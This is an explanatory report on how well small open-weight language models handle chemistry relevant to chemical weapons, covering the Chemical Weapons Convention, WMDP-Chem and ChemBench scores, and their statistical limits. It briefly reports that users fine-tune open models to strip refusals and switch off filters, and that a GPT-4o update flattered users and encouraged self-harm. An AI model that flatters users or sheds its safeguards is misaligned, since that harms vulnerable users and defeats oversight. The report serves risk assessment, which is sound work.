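# Chemistry and chemical-weapons-relevant capability in small open language models

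## What small open models are and what chemical capability would mean

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and modify it. These are called open-weight models. Whether small open-weight models could help someone make a chemical weapon involves several questions, because knowing chemistry, planning a synthesis, working in a laboratory and changing what a person can achieve are different things.

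An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open source" one, though people often use the terms as synonyms. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. An outsider can therefore test how a model answers chemistry questions but usually cannot look up which chemistry texts it was trained on.

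### Size, and two ways of counting it

"Small" has no agreed meaning for language models. A workable limit is about 35 billion total parameters, roughly what a single workstation can hold. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 35 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes. The itemised figures in *ProQuant* (2026) for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, add up to 69 gigabytes without the component that handles images. Users can shrink a model by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits with some loss of precision. At four bits, the same model needs a little over 17 gigabytes.

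Quantization also makes the size limit a convention rather than a physical one, because it reduces the memory a model needs. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger, with 116.8 billion, fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. Developers also continue to release models for ordinary computers. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, can run on a single computer (Dent, 2026, *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*), and a model that Thinking Machines released in November runs on a laptop (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*).

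Many current models have two parameter counts, the total and the number used for each token, and mistaking the second for the first makes a model look much smaller than it is. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that each of the model's 40 layers has 256 experts, of which the router picks 8, plus one more that every token passes through. The model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, hence the "A3B" in its name.

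The active count determines how much computation each token takes. It doesn't affect memory use, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. The count can also be changed after training. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports cutting the experts in use from eight to four in the successor model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With a suitable adjustment, accuracy on 2,000 test items went from 81.65% to 81.30%, a difference well within chance, and memory use did not change.

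Total parameter count is also the better guide to a model's knowledge of chemistry. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Alibaba Cloud reports 86.0% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token, and 85.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, a "dense" model that uses all 27 billion. OpenAI's two models fit the same pattern. The larger has only modestly more active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion) but more than five times as many in total. With the longest reasoning setting and no tools, they score close together on a 2024 mathematics competition (95.8% and 92.1%) but further apart on the hardest GPQA questions (80.1% and 71.5%). OpenAI attributes the smaller model's lag on knowledge-heavy tests to its size. However, the larger model also had nearly ten times the training computation, so the gap may not be due to size alone.

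Those figures also depend on how long the model reasons. In a reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and users can often choose how long it does this. The smaller OpenAI model scores 56.8% on the same GPQA questions at its lowest setting and 71.5% at its highest, so a small model's score means little unless the tester also reports the setting.

### What changes when the weights are public

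A company that hosts a model can read users' queries, filter queries and answers, and close accounts. When a model runs on someone's own workstation, the developer can do none of this and has no logs, because it never receives the queries. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch off any filter released with the weights.

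Release is also permanent. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but once it has released the model it cannot recall it, even if it finds that it misjudged the chemical risk.

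The third difference is that users can modify an open model by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on their own examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Removing a model's tendency to refuse gives users access to chemical knowledge already in the model, while training it on new chemical text may add to that knowledge. Most published scores describe models as released, so a refusal in such a test does not show what the model could answer after a user has trained the refusal away.

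Tse and colleagues argue that the hardware and skill needed to run and fine-tune the largest open models concentrate misuse among well-resourced actors. That barrier mostly disappears for a model that fits on a workstation, leaving the small model's limited capability as the remaining constraint.

Private use has legitimate purposes too. A firm can ask about unpublished compounds without sending them to anyone, and independent researchers can examine a model without its maker's permission. But reports of misuse come largely from companies monitoring their own hosted services, and those companies have no logs of private use. A lack of reports about small open models is therefore weak evidence that nobody misuses them.

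### What the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. It also commits them to encourage peaceful chemistry. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), lists this duty alongside the prohibitions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the treaty.

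The legal definition of a chemical weapon covers much more than a shell or bomb filled with poison. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, includes toxic chemicals, their precursors (the substances that react to form them), munitions and devices designed to release them, and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions. Each counts as a chemical weapon on its own. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals.

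Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless someone holds it for a purpose the treaty allows, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Without this exception, the treaty would outlaw much of industry. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, the Schedules, which are used for declaration and inspection and do not define what is banned. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* states that a chemical intended as a weapon is one whether or not any list names it. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article from a disarmament website, explains that the drafters wanted to cover substances that nobody had yet invented.

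Much of the relevant chemistry, both knowledge and materials, is therefore dual-use, meaning that it serves peaceful work and could also serve a weapon. A pharmaceutical chemist and someone making a weapon could ask the same question about how to separate a product from its impurities. The treaty can separate the two uses by purpose, but a test question doesn't show why someone would ask it, so whoever writes a test of "hazardous" chemistry has to use their own judgement about what counts as hazardous.

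Developers can try to keep dangerous chemistry out of a model by filtering its training data. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to give durable protection when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes a niche topic. Removing all of chemistry would mean giving up a useful model.

### Four things that "chemical capability" can mean

The first kind of chemical capability is recalling facts. A model that gives aspirin's structure, or the family of compounds it belongs to, is drawing on text from its training data. Such facts are easy to test and mostly easy to find elsewhere.

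Planning a synthesis is harder. Chemists usually do it by retrosynthesis, working backwards from the target molecule to simpler starting materials. For aspirin, a chemist notices that one bond is easy to form, splits the molecule there on paper, and recognises one of the two pieces as salicylic acid, which suppliers sell. Larger molecules take many such steps, with several options at each. A plan can also look sensible but fail in the lab. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of scientific advisers therefore separates route planning from reaction prediction, which is forecasting whether a proposed reaction will succeed under given conditions. A model may be good at planning routes but poor at predicting reactions.

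Carrying out the plan then requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into text, such as recognising that a reaction has stalled or guessing why a procedure that worked last week does not work today. The OPCW group lists the need for extensive tacit knowledge in troubleshooting, optimisation and scale-up among the historical barriers to illicit production, along with access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. A language model can comment on a failed reaction only from the descriptions or images the user provides, and it supplies no materials.

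The same group expects some of these barriers to weaken. Synthesis-planning software already shortens the search for a route, and automated laboratories, some of which accept instructions over the internet, could reduce the need for hands-on experience. But the planning tools the group describes are largely specialised programs built on reaction databases, and automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. A small general model might operate such tools, but that is separate from what it can do without them.

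The last meaning is uplift, the extra success a person has at a task with a model compared with using other sources, such as a search engine. A model that answers every question correctly provides no uplift if the person could easily have found the answers by searching. But a poor recall score doesn't rule out uplift, because users can give the model the documents it lacks and ask it to explain them. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise, since an experienced chemist gains little from textbook facts and a beginner may be unable to use a good plan. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) surveyed twelve AI developers' safety policies and found that the people they describe range from someone without subject expertise to a specialist with a doctorate, and that several policies don't describe anyone.

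Marginal risk is the risk that a new release adds to what existing models and sources already make possible. If an equally capable model has been free to download for a year, a new one may give a beginner real uplift but add almost no marginal risk.

A weapons effort also involves more than synthesis. Broadly, someone must acquire materials, make the substance, purify it, store it and deliver it. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier stages. If everything except making the substance has a combined 1% chance of success, even perfect help with making it cannot raise the overall chance above 1%. Gains at several stages multiply, which is a reason to assess more than reaction chemistry. The effect of help also depends on the actor. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists state programmes,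 terrorist or criminal groups and lone individuals as possible sources of new chemical weapons. Of these, a state with trained chemists has the least use for a small model's advice.

### Which evidence bears on which

Asking volunteers to make a warfare agent with a model's help would be unsafe, so most of the evidence comes from proxy tests, which instead test knowledge close to the dangerous task. Zhang groups the methods into automated assessments, red-teaming (in which experts act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from a model) and human uplift trials. Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but never that it is safe. A high score on a proxy test falls short of showing danger, because it shows only that one possible obstacle is missing.

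Multiple-choice tests measure recall, whether they cover hazardous topics, like the 408 questions in WMDP-Chem, or general chemistry. They may also require some reasoning, but they don't require the model to produce a plan. Evidence about planning has to come from tasks in which the model proposes a route to a harmless molecule and a person or program checks each step. Developers' pre-release assessments usually mix recall, planning and written troubleshooting problems, so how much they show depends on which of these the developer included and whether it tested the model only as released.

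Laboratory execution is the hardest of the four to study. Written troubleshooting questions approximate it, but they test only the part of practical skill that can be put into words. Better evidence would come from comparing people doing harmless bench work with and without a model. Measuring uplift requires the same comparison between groups, on whatever task the trial sets. Such trials are rarer in chemistry than in biology, partly because people disagree about how the possible harms compare. Records of past attacks provide a baseline by showing how far people got without a model and where they failed.

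## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous chemical knowledge

The main public test of hazardous chemical knowledge is WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Anyone can download the questions and test an open model on them. Two research groups have tested enough small models to allow comparisons between sizes, generations and reasoning modes.

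### How experts wrote and filtered the questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) bases its chemistry questions on a threat model, which describes five stages of a chemical attack: obtaining materials, making the substance, purifying and checking it, transporting it, and deploying it. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about problems an attacker might face, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The full benchmark, which also covers biology and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000 to develop.

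Publishing dangerous questions and answers would help an attacker, so the writers aimed for knowledge close to the dangerous kind. In chemistry, the hazard varies widely within a single topic, and they collected questions near the boundary of what they considered sensitive. Experts flagged questions that crossed it, and the project dropped them immediately. Two more specialists judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. The public set leaves out the questions reviewers considered especially hazardous, according to the Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark*.

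WMDP-Chem measures knowledge that experts thought safe to publish. Li and colleagues tested whether scores on the public questions also track more dangerous knowledge, but only for biology. They gave 122 sensitive biology questions, which they had removed from the public set, to two open models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. Both models did about as well on these questions as on the public ones. Li and colleagues report no such check for chemistry, so the link between WMDP-Chem scores and more dangerous knowledge rests on the judgement of the people who wrote and reviewed the questions.

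The 2024 paper breaks down the 412 chemistry questions in an earlier version of the benchmark. The largest category is general knowledge of the substances and their properties, with 130 questions, followed by synthesis (78), deployment (65), sourcing (41), analysis (21), purification (20) and avoiding detection (15). The other 42 are miscellaneous. The whole benchmark later shrank from 4,157 questions to 3,668, the number now given by Scale Labs, the research arm of one of the organisations behind it.

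Synthesis makes up less than a fifth of the test, so a model could score well overall while doing poorly on it. The questions cover explosives as well as chemical weapons, so the overall score does not measure knowledge of chemical weapons alone. Neither of the two groups that tested small models published scores by category.

### How a model's answers become a score

Testers use two scoring methods. Li and colleagues used the likelihood of each answer letter. The tester shows the model the question and its four options, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply. The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer:

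answer(q) = arg max P(c | q), where c is A, B, C or D

The model's answer to question q is the letter c with the highest probability, P(c | q), and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Confidence doesn't affect the score. A model that assigns 20% to A, 45% to B, 25% to C and 10% to D answers B and gets the same credit as a model that assigns 97% to B. The model also can't reason before answering, because the method uses only the first token.

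The alternative to likelihood scoring is to let the model write an answer. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a public implementation of the test, prompts the model to reply with the word "ANSWER" and one letter, then calculates accuracy. A model with a reasoning mode can work through the options before giving the letter. A refusal receives no credit, whereas likelihood scoring produces a letter even for a model that would have refused.

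In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to recognise the right answer. Suppose a model is asked which chemical group aspirin contains, and the options are an ester, an amide, a nitrile and a thiol. A model that has learned that aspirin contains no nitrogen or sulphur can rule out the last three and get full credit without recalling anything about esters. Someone using a model in practice would not have four options to give it.

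### Scores in mid-2025

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) provides the most useful set of scores for small models. It tested 18 open and closed models available by 10 July 2025. Each model took the test once and wrote out its answers. The table below includes 95% sampling margins calculated from the scores.

| Model | WMDP-Chem (%) | Margin (points) | WMDP-Bio (%) |
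|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | ±4.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.7 | ±4.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, no reasoning | 54.7 | ±4.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B, reasoning | 61.8 | ±4.7 | 78.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 65.0 | ±4.6 | 79.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 59.8 | ±4.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen-3-32B, no reasoning | 60.3 | ±4.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning | 67.2 | ±4.6 | 83.4 |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model) | 69.6 | ±4.5 | 82.2 |
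| o4-mini (best in biology) | 71.8 | ±4.4 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (best in chemistry) | 79.4 | ±3.9 | 85.2 |
| Two human experts | 43.3 | | 60.5 |

Developers have released several newer generations of small models since these scores were measured. In mid-2025, a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters could score far above chance, and the best small models were about ten points behind the best model tested. QwQ-32B scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o (69.9%) and Llama-3.1-405B (69.4%), which has more than twelve times as many parameters.

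Many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The 408 questions are a sample of all the questions that experts could have written, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. If a model answers a share p of such questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/408). For Qwen-2.5-7B this is √(0.537 × 0.463/408), or about 2.5 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 4.8 points. For Mistral Small the margin is 4.6 points.

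A difference between two models is less certain than either score, because both scores carry error. Combining the standard errors for two small models gives a margin of roughly 6.5 to 7 points on the difference between them. The 11-point gap between Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral Small exceeds this margin, as do the gaps of nearly ten points or more between Gemini 2.5 Flash and every small model. The half-point difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B is well within the margin. Mistral Small's 3-point lead over Qwen-3-8B with reasoning and QwQ-32B's lead of under 5 points over Mistral Small are also within it.

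That calculation is probably too strict because it treats the two scores as independent. The models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones, so a difference between their scores is more reliable than the calculation suggests. A proper calculation requires data on which questions each model got right. If Qwen-3-8B's two modes differed on a fifth of the questions, for example, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 4.3 points instead of 6.8.

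This matters for reasoning mode, which added 7.1 points for Qwen-3-8B and 6.9 for Qwen-3-32B, both barely above the strict margin. The 21 combinations of model and mode allow 210 comparisons, so a few differences of this size would appear by chance. But the two gains are similar, and QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built on Qwen-2.5 with extra training in reasoning, beats Qwen-2.5-32B by 9.8 points. It is fairly safe to conclude that reasoning helps small models on this test.

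With reasoning switched off, the Qwen-3 models scored only slightly higher than the Qwen-2.5 models. Qwen-3-8B scored one point above Qwen-2.5-7B, and Qwen-3-32B scored half a point above Qwen-2.5-32B. The reasoning setting affected these models' scores more than the generation did.

### From half a billion parameters upwards

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used the likelihood method to test two model families over a wider range of sizes, starting with models small enough to run on a phone. The scores below are for the models as released.

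| Model | WMDP-Chem (%) | WMDP-Bio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 37 | 51 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44 | 67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50 | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 61 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 73 | 85 |

Seven models appear in both groups' results, and each model's two chemistry scores differ by less than four points. This agreement is reassuring because the groups scored the answers in different ways. It also suggests that refusals had little effect on these models' scores, since refusals could have lowered only the written-answer results.

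Chemistry scores rise with model size throughout, but slowly. Between Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Qwen-2.5-72B, the number of parameters grows 144-fold and the chemistry score rises by 27 points, or just under 4 points per doubling. The Qwen models make most of their biology gain by 7 billion parameters, but only about half of their chemistry gain. Biology scores rise by 24 points between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and by only 9 more between 7 and 72 billion, while chemistry scores rise by 13 and then 14 points over the same ranges.

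### Why small models trail further in chemistry than in biology

In the Shanghai results, Qwen-2.5-7B scores 14 points below the best model in biology and 26 points below the best model in chemistry. The chemistry gap is about 12 points wider, which is more than the sampling margin of about 7 points on that difference. On its face, this suggests that small models are especially weak in hazardous chemistry.

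But the result depends heavily on the model used for comparison. The best model in biology was o4-mini, and the best in chemistry was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen-2.5-7B trails o4-mini by 14 points in biology and 18 in chemistry, and that 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. It trails DeepSeek-R1, a 685-billion-parameter reasoning model, by 13 points in biology and 25 in chemistry. In Li and colleagues' 2024 results, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr trailed GPT-4 by about 16 points in both subjects. Some leading models are unusually strong in chemistry, which widens the gap when small models are compared with them.

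Measured by wrong answers, small models are at much the same relative disadvantage in biology and chemistry. Qwen-2.5-7B got 26.5% of the biology questions wrong, against 12.3% for the best model, and 46.3% of the chemistry questions, against 20.6%, so it made about 2.2 times as many errors as the best model in both subjects. The ratio is 1.7 in both subjects for Mistral Small, and 1.4 in biology and 1.5 in chemistry for QwQ-32B. The gap in percentage points is wider in chemistry because every model makes more mistakes there, which leaves more room for scores to differ.

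The absolute number of errors still matters to a user. If someone needed five facts of this difficulty and the model's errors were independent, a model with 54% accuracy would get all five right about 4% of the time, and one with 79% accuracy would do so about 32% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and users can check answers elsewhere, but a model that misses almost half of these questions is an unreliable reference on its own.

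The chemistry test may be harder because its questions need more calculation or more steps of inference. If so, reasoning mode should help more in chemistry than in biology. It raised Qwen-3-8B's score by 7.1 points in chemistry and 1.6 in biology, and Qwen-3-32B's by 6.9 and 0.5. Biology scores had less room to improve, but that does not fully explain the difference. Reasoning removed about a sixth of each model's chemistry errors, compared with only 7% of the 8B model's biology errors and 3% of the 32B model's.

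Working through the options seems to matter more in chemistry. It is unclear from the scores whether the model is doing arithmetic, recalling a property and drawing an inference from it, or eliminating wrong options. Reasoning also does not remove the disadvantage of small models. With reasoning, Qwen-3-8B closed less than a third of its gap to the best chemistry score and remained almost 18 points behind.

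The chemistry test may also rely on rarer facts, which larger models retain better. If this explained the difference between the two subjects, size should help more in chemistry when reasoning plays no part. In the Shanghai results, moving from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-405B adds slightly more points in chemistry (16) than in biology (13.5), but it removes a smaller share of the errors (35% in chemistry and 48% in biology). Rare facts may well account for many of the errors in both subjects, but these results are not evidence that they explain the difference.

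Training data is harder to examine because developers rarely publish it. Li and colleagues note that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, which would make biology easier for models of every size. They say nothing similar about chemistry. Two very large models tested without a reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, scored within a point of each other in biology, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.2% in chemistry, almost 8 points above Llama-3.1-405B. Something in the models' training probably explains the chemistry gap, because neither the reasoning setting nor the general difficulty of chemistry can.

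Two experts in each subject averaged 43.3% in chemistry and 60.5% in biology, which suggests that people also find the chemistry questions harder. Qwen-2.5-7B exceeded those averages by 10 points in chemistry and 13 in biology. Overall, the evidence suggests that WMDP-Chem is harder than WMDP-Bio for nearly all test-takers, partly because more of its answers have to be worked out, and that small models have no clear weakness specific to chemistry.

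Multiple-choice tests may also understate the difference between small and large models. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on medical questions. The larger models led by an average of 8.7 points with answer options and 13.4 points without them. The pattern held, with somewhat smaller leads, when open models of known size replaced two of the larger ones. These results may not carry over from medicine to hazardous chemistry. If they do, a small model that scores close to a large one on WMDP-Chem would fall further behind when a user asks an open question.

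### What passing the expert baseline shows

Every model in the Shanghai results, including those with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored higher than the human experts in chemistry. This comparison is not enough to support Shanghai AI Lab's conclusion that hazardous chemical knowledge could be readily accessible across current models, which would lower barriers to misuse.

The 43.3% baseline, which the laboratory takes from Dev and colleagues (2025), is based on two people's scores. Two scores are almost no evidence of how experts in general would do. If one person had scored 38.3% and the other 48.3%, the standard 95% interval for the average expert would be 43.3% plus or minus 64 points, which covers every possible score. A different pair of chemists, perhaps with experience in defence or explosives, might have scored far higher.

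The two experts also worked without reference materials. This allows a fair comparison of memory, but it does not measure uplift, since someone planning an attack would have a search engine. Chemists specialise, but the test covers subjects from physical properties to sourcing and deployment. A language model trained on a vast range of text can beat a specialist on breadth and still be much worse than a specialist at any one of those subjects.

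Even very small models scored as well as the experts. Qwen-2.5-1.5B matched their 44%, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 46%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to have a professional chemist's command of dangerous chemistry. More plausibly, it has absorbed many scattered facts, the multiple-choice format rewards partial knowledge, and the expert baseline is low.

Expert baselines also vary with the test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that experts scored 48% on its private chemistry questions and 38% on its private biology questions, whereas experts did better in biology on WMDP. A model's margin over "experts" depends on who wrote the questions and who answered them, so comparing margins across subjects is risky.

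Shanghai AI Lab also sets a "yellow line", an early-warning threshold beyond which it recommends stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In chemistry, the line is based on a safety score that averages five measures, with higher scores meaning safer. Three are error rates on WMDP-Chem, on toxicity and safety questions from the general test ChemBench, and on a test of predicting whether molecules are toxic. The other two are refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests.

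The laboratory set the line at 51.3%, the average of five percentages. The first is the experts' error rate on WMDP-Chem, 56.7%. The laboratory had no human scores for the other two knowledge tests, so it assumed that experts would get 80% right, an error rate of 20% on each. The last two percentages are both 80%, the share of requests it required models to refuse in each of the two sets of harmful requests.

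Under the same formula, the published scores put only one of the 21 combinations of model and mode on the safe side of the line, Llama-3.1-8B at 68.1%. Qwen-2.5-7B gets 41.3%, even though its WMDP-Chem score is almost the same as Llama's. The two models differ mainly in refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of the requests in one harmful set and 81.3% in the other, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 4.4% and 31.1%. Users can train refusals out of an open-weight model, so Llama's higher result largely reflects a safeguard that may not last. Reporting knowledge and refusals separately would make more sense for such models.

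The laboratory calls the line a preliminary reference and asks for detailed threat modelling before anyone relies on it. It also lists a finding that weakens its stronger conclusions. In earlier studies, models gave people no significant uplift over the internet alone, even though GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP questions correctly. However, the laboratory did not try hard to get the models' best performance, so its results may understate what they could do.

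Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. A small model that passes the expert baseline can recognise many relevant facts, but it may not be able to guide anyone through using them.

### Leaked questions, saturation and newer models

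WMDP has been public since March 2024, so later models may have been trained on its questions and answers. A model that has memorised them would score well without knowing more chemistry. Unlike a fact learned from a paper or textbook, which may be useful in other contexts, a memorised answer letter is useless outside the test.

Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B both date from 2023, before the benchmark's release, so neither can have seen the published questions. Zephyr scored 44.2% in chemistry, level with the two experts, and Yi scored 54.4%, well above them, so leakage cannot explain why small models pass the baseline. Llama-3.1-8B later scored about 9 points more than Zephyr-7B, but the scores alone do not show how much of that rise, if any, came from leakage rather than real improvement.

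New questions would give better evidence. Li and colleagues suggest writing them from papers published after a model finished training. Private question sets such as AISI's also reduce the problem, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions or test small open models on them.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to separate the strongest ones. This has largely happened in biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* identifies three main families of public biology benchmarks, including WMDP, and judges all of them largely saturated except a test of practical virology. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and model ability together. They found that many biology tasks no longer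 provide useful information, but that a set of hard ones still separates recent models.

Scores on WMDP-Chem had more room to rise. The best score in mid-2025 was 79.4%, and small models mostly scored between 50% and 70%, a range where the test can still distinguish between them. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a post from when GPT-5 was among the leading models, reports that frontier models' chemistry scores had risen only slightly over the previous year. The highest achievable score may be below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Developers still use the benchmark, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a WMDP section.

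Developers and outside testers seem not to have published 2026 WMDP-Chem scores for the current small Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models or for gpt-oss-20b. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the Shanghai tests and added newer models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but it repeated only five of the original risk areas and left out biology and chemistry. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has WMDP-Chem scores for four open models, including gpt-oss-120b at 73.3%, but not for gpt-oss-20b.

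Newer small models would probably score higher than those of mid-2025. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen-3-32B scored 68.2% in the Shanghai tests, while Alibaba Cloud now reports 86.0% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model of similar total size. The test setups may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap.

It is uncertain how much of that improvement would carry over to WMDP-Chem. In the Shanghai results, Qwen-3-32B scored within two points of DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA but almost 12 points below it on WMDP-Chem. A small model can nearly match a far larger one on difficult science questions and still do worse on the specific facts that WMDP-Chem covers, so a new GPQA score is not a substitute for the missing WMDP-Chem score.

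## General chemistry exams and what small models get wrong

Small models beat the expert baseline on WMDP-Chem, but that test covers a narrow range of hazardous topics and uses four-option multiple-choice questions. Exams in ordinary chemistry cover far more topics, and some also require a model to calculate, write its own answer or work from a molecule's structure. They therefore give a better idea than WMDP-Chem of how much chemistry a model knows.

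### ChemBench and the chemists who took it

ChemBench, which Mirza and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, is the best known of these exams. The Inspect Evals version has 2,786 questions, two fewer than the original because it leaves out duplicates. The questions draw on undergraduate and graduate courses and fall into nine groups: general, organic, inorganic, physical, analytical and technical chemistry; materials science; toxicity and safety; and "chemical preference", which tests intuition about molecules. Some are multiple choice and others need a written answer. A program finds the answer in the model's reply by matching a text pattern, then marks it right or wrong.

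*Behind the ChemBench Paper*, an account by the research group's leader, describes how members of the group collected and reviewed the questions daily. They didn't know whether 20%, 50% or 80% would be an impressive score, so they invited colleagues from their chemistry department to take the test. The questions stored molecules as SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Most chemists don't read SMILES comfortably, so the group built a website that drew the molecules.

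Leading models did better than the chemists on large parts of the test, and many models beat the doctoral students who took part. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a news report on the earlier preprint, says the models did better in every topic area but could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge how well they had done.

The result is for leading models, not small ones, and as with WMDP-Chem, the test's breadth favours models over specialists. The group leader also thinks that if models do so well on the questions departments set their students, chemists need to reconsider what those questions test.

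The ChemLLM project, which trained a language model specifically for chemistry, published its own test called ChemBench, which is unrelated to the exam of the same name that the chemists took. *ChemLLM*, a summary of that work, describes nine types of task, such as converting names and predicting reactions. The model beat GPT-3.5 on all the main tasks and GPT-4 on two, but it does badly on most of the independent tests described below.

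### Why strong models score below 50% on toxicity and safety

The toxicity and safety questions are the part of ChemBench closest to chemical weapons. Shanghai AI Lab gave these 675 questions to the same models that were tested on WMDP-Chem. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 30.0%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0%, and Qwen-3-8B scored 31.4% without reasoning and 38.7% with it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 47.7%. The sampling margin on each score is under 4 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the small models' lower scores, but the strong models did poorly too.

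Shanghai AI Lab doesn't explain the low scores. Refusals may not be the cause, even though a model that declines to discuss poisons gets no credit. The two highest scorers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini, refused harmful chemistry requests more often than most models did in the lab's other tests.

Limited memory is a more plausible explanation, but it can't be the only one. Going from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-405B removed about a third of the errors on WMDP-Chem but only a tenth of the errors here. If larger models remembered more of the relevant facts, a fifty-fold increase in size should have helped more. Perhaps many of the facts are so rare in text that even the largest models don't retain them. For example, a compound's official hazard classification depends on test results and regulators' decisions, so a chemist couldn't work it out from general principles and would look it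 up.

Scoring may also lower the results, because when a question has several correct options and the model must choose exactly the right set, a partly correct answer gets no credit. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 85% of the time would get all five right only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), assuming independent errors. That is close to what the strong models scored, but how much the scoring explains depends on how many of the 675 questions have this format. A measured human score would also help, because Shanghai AI Lab assumed the 80% it used for experts.

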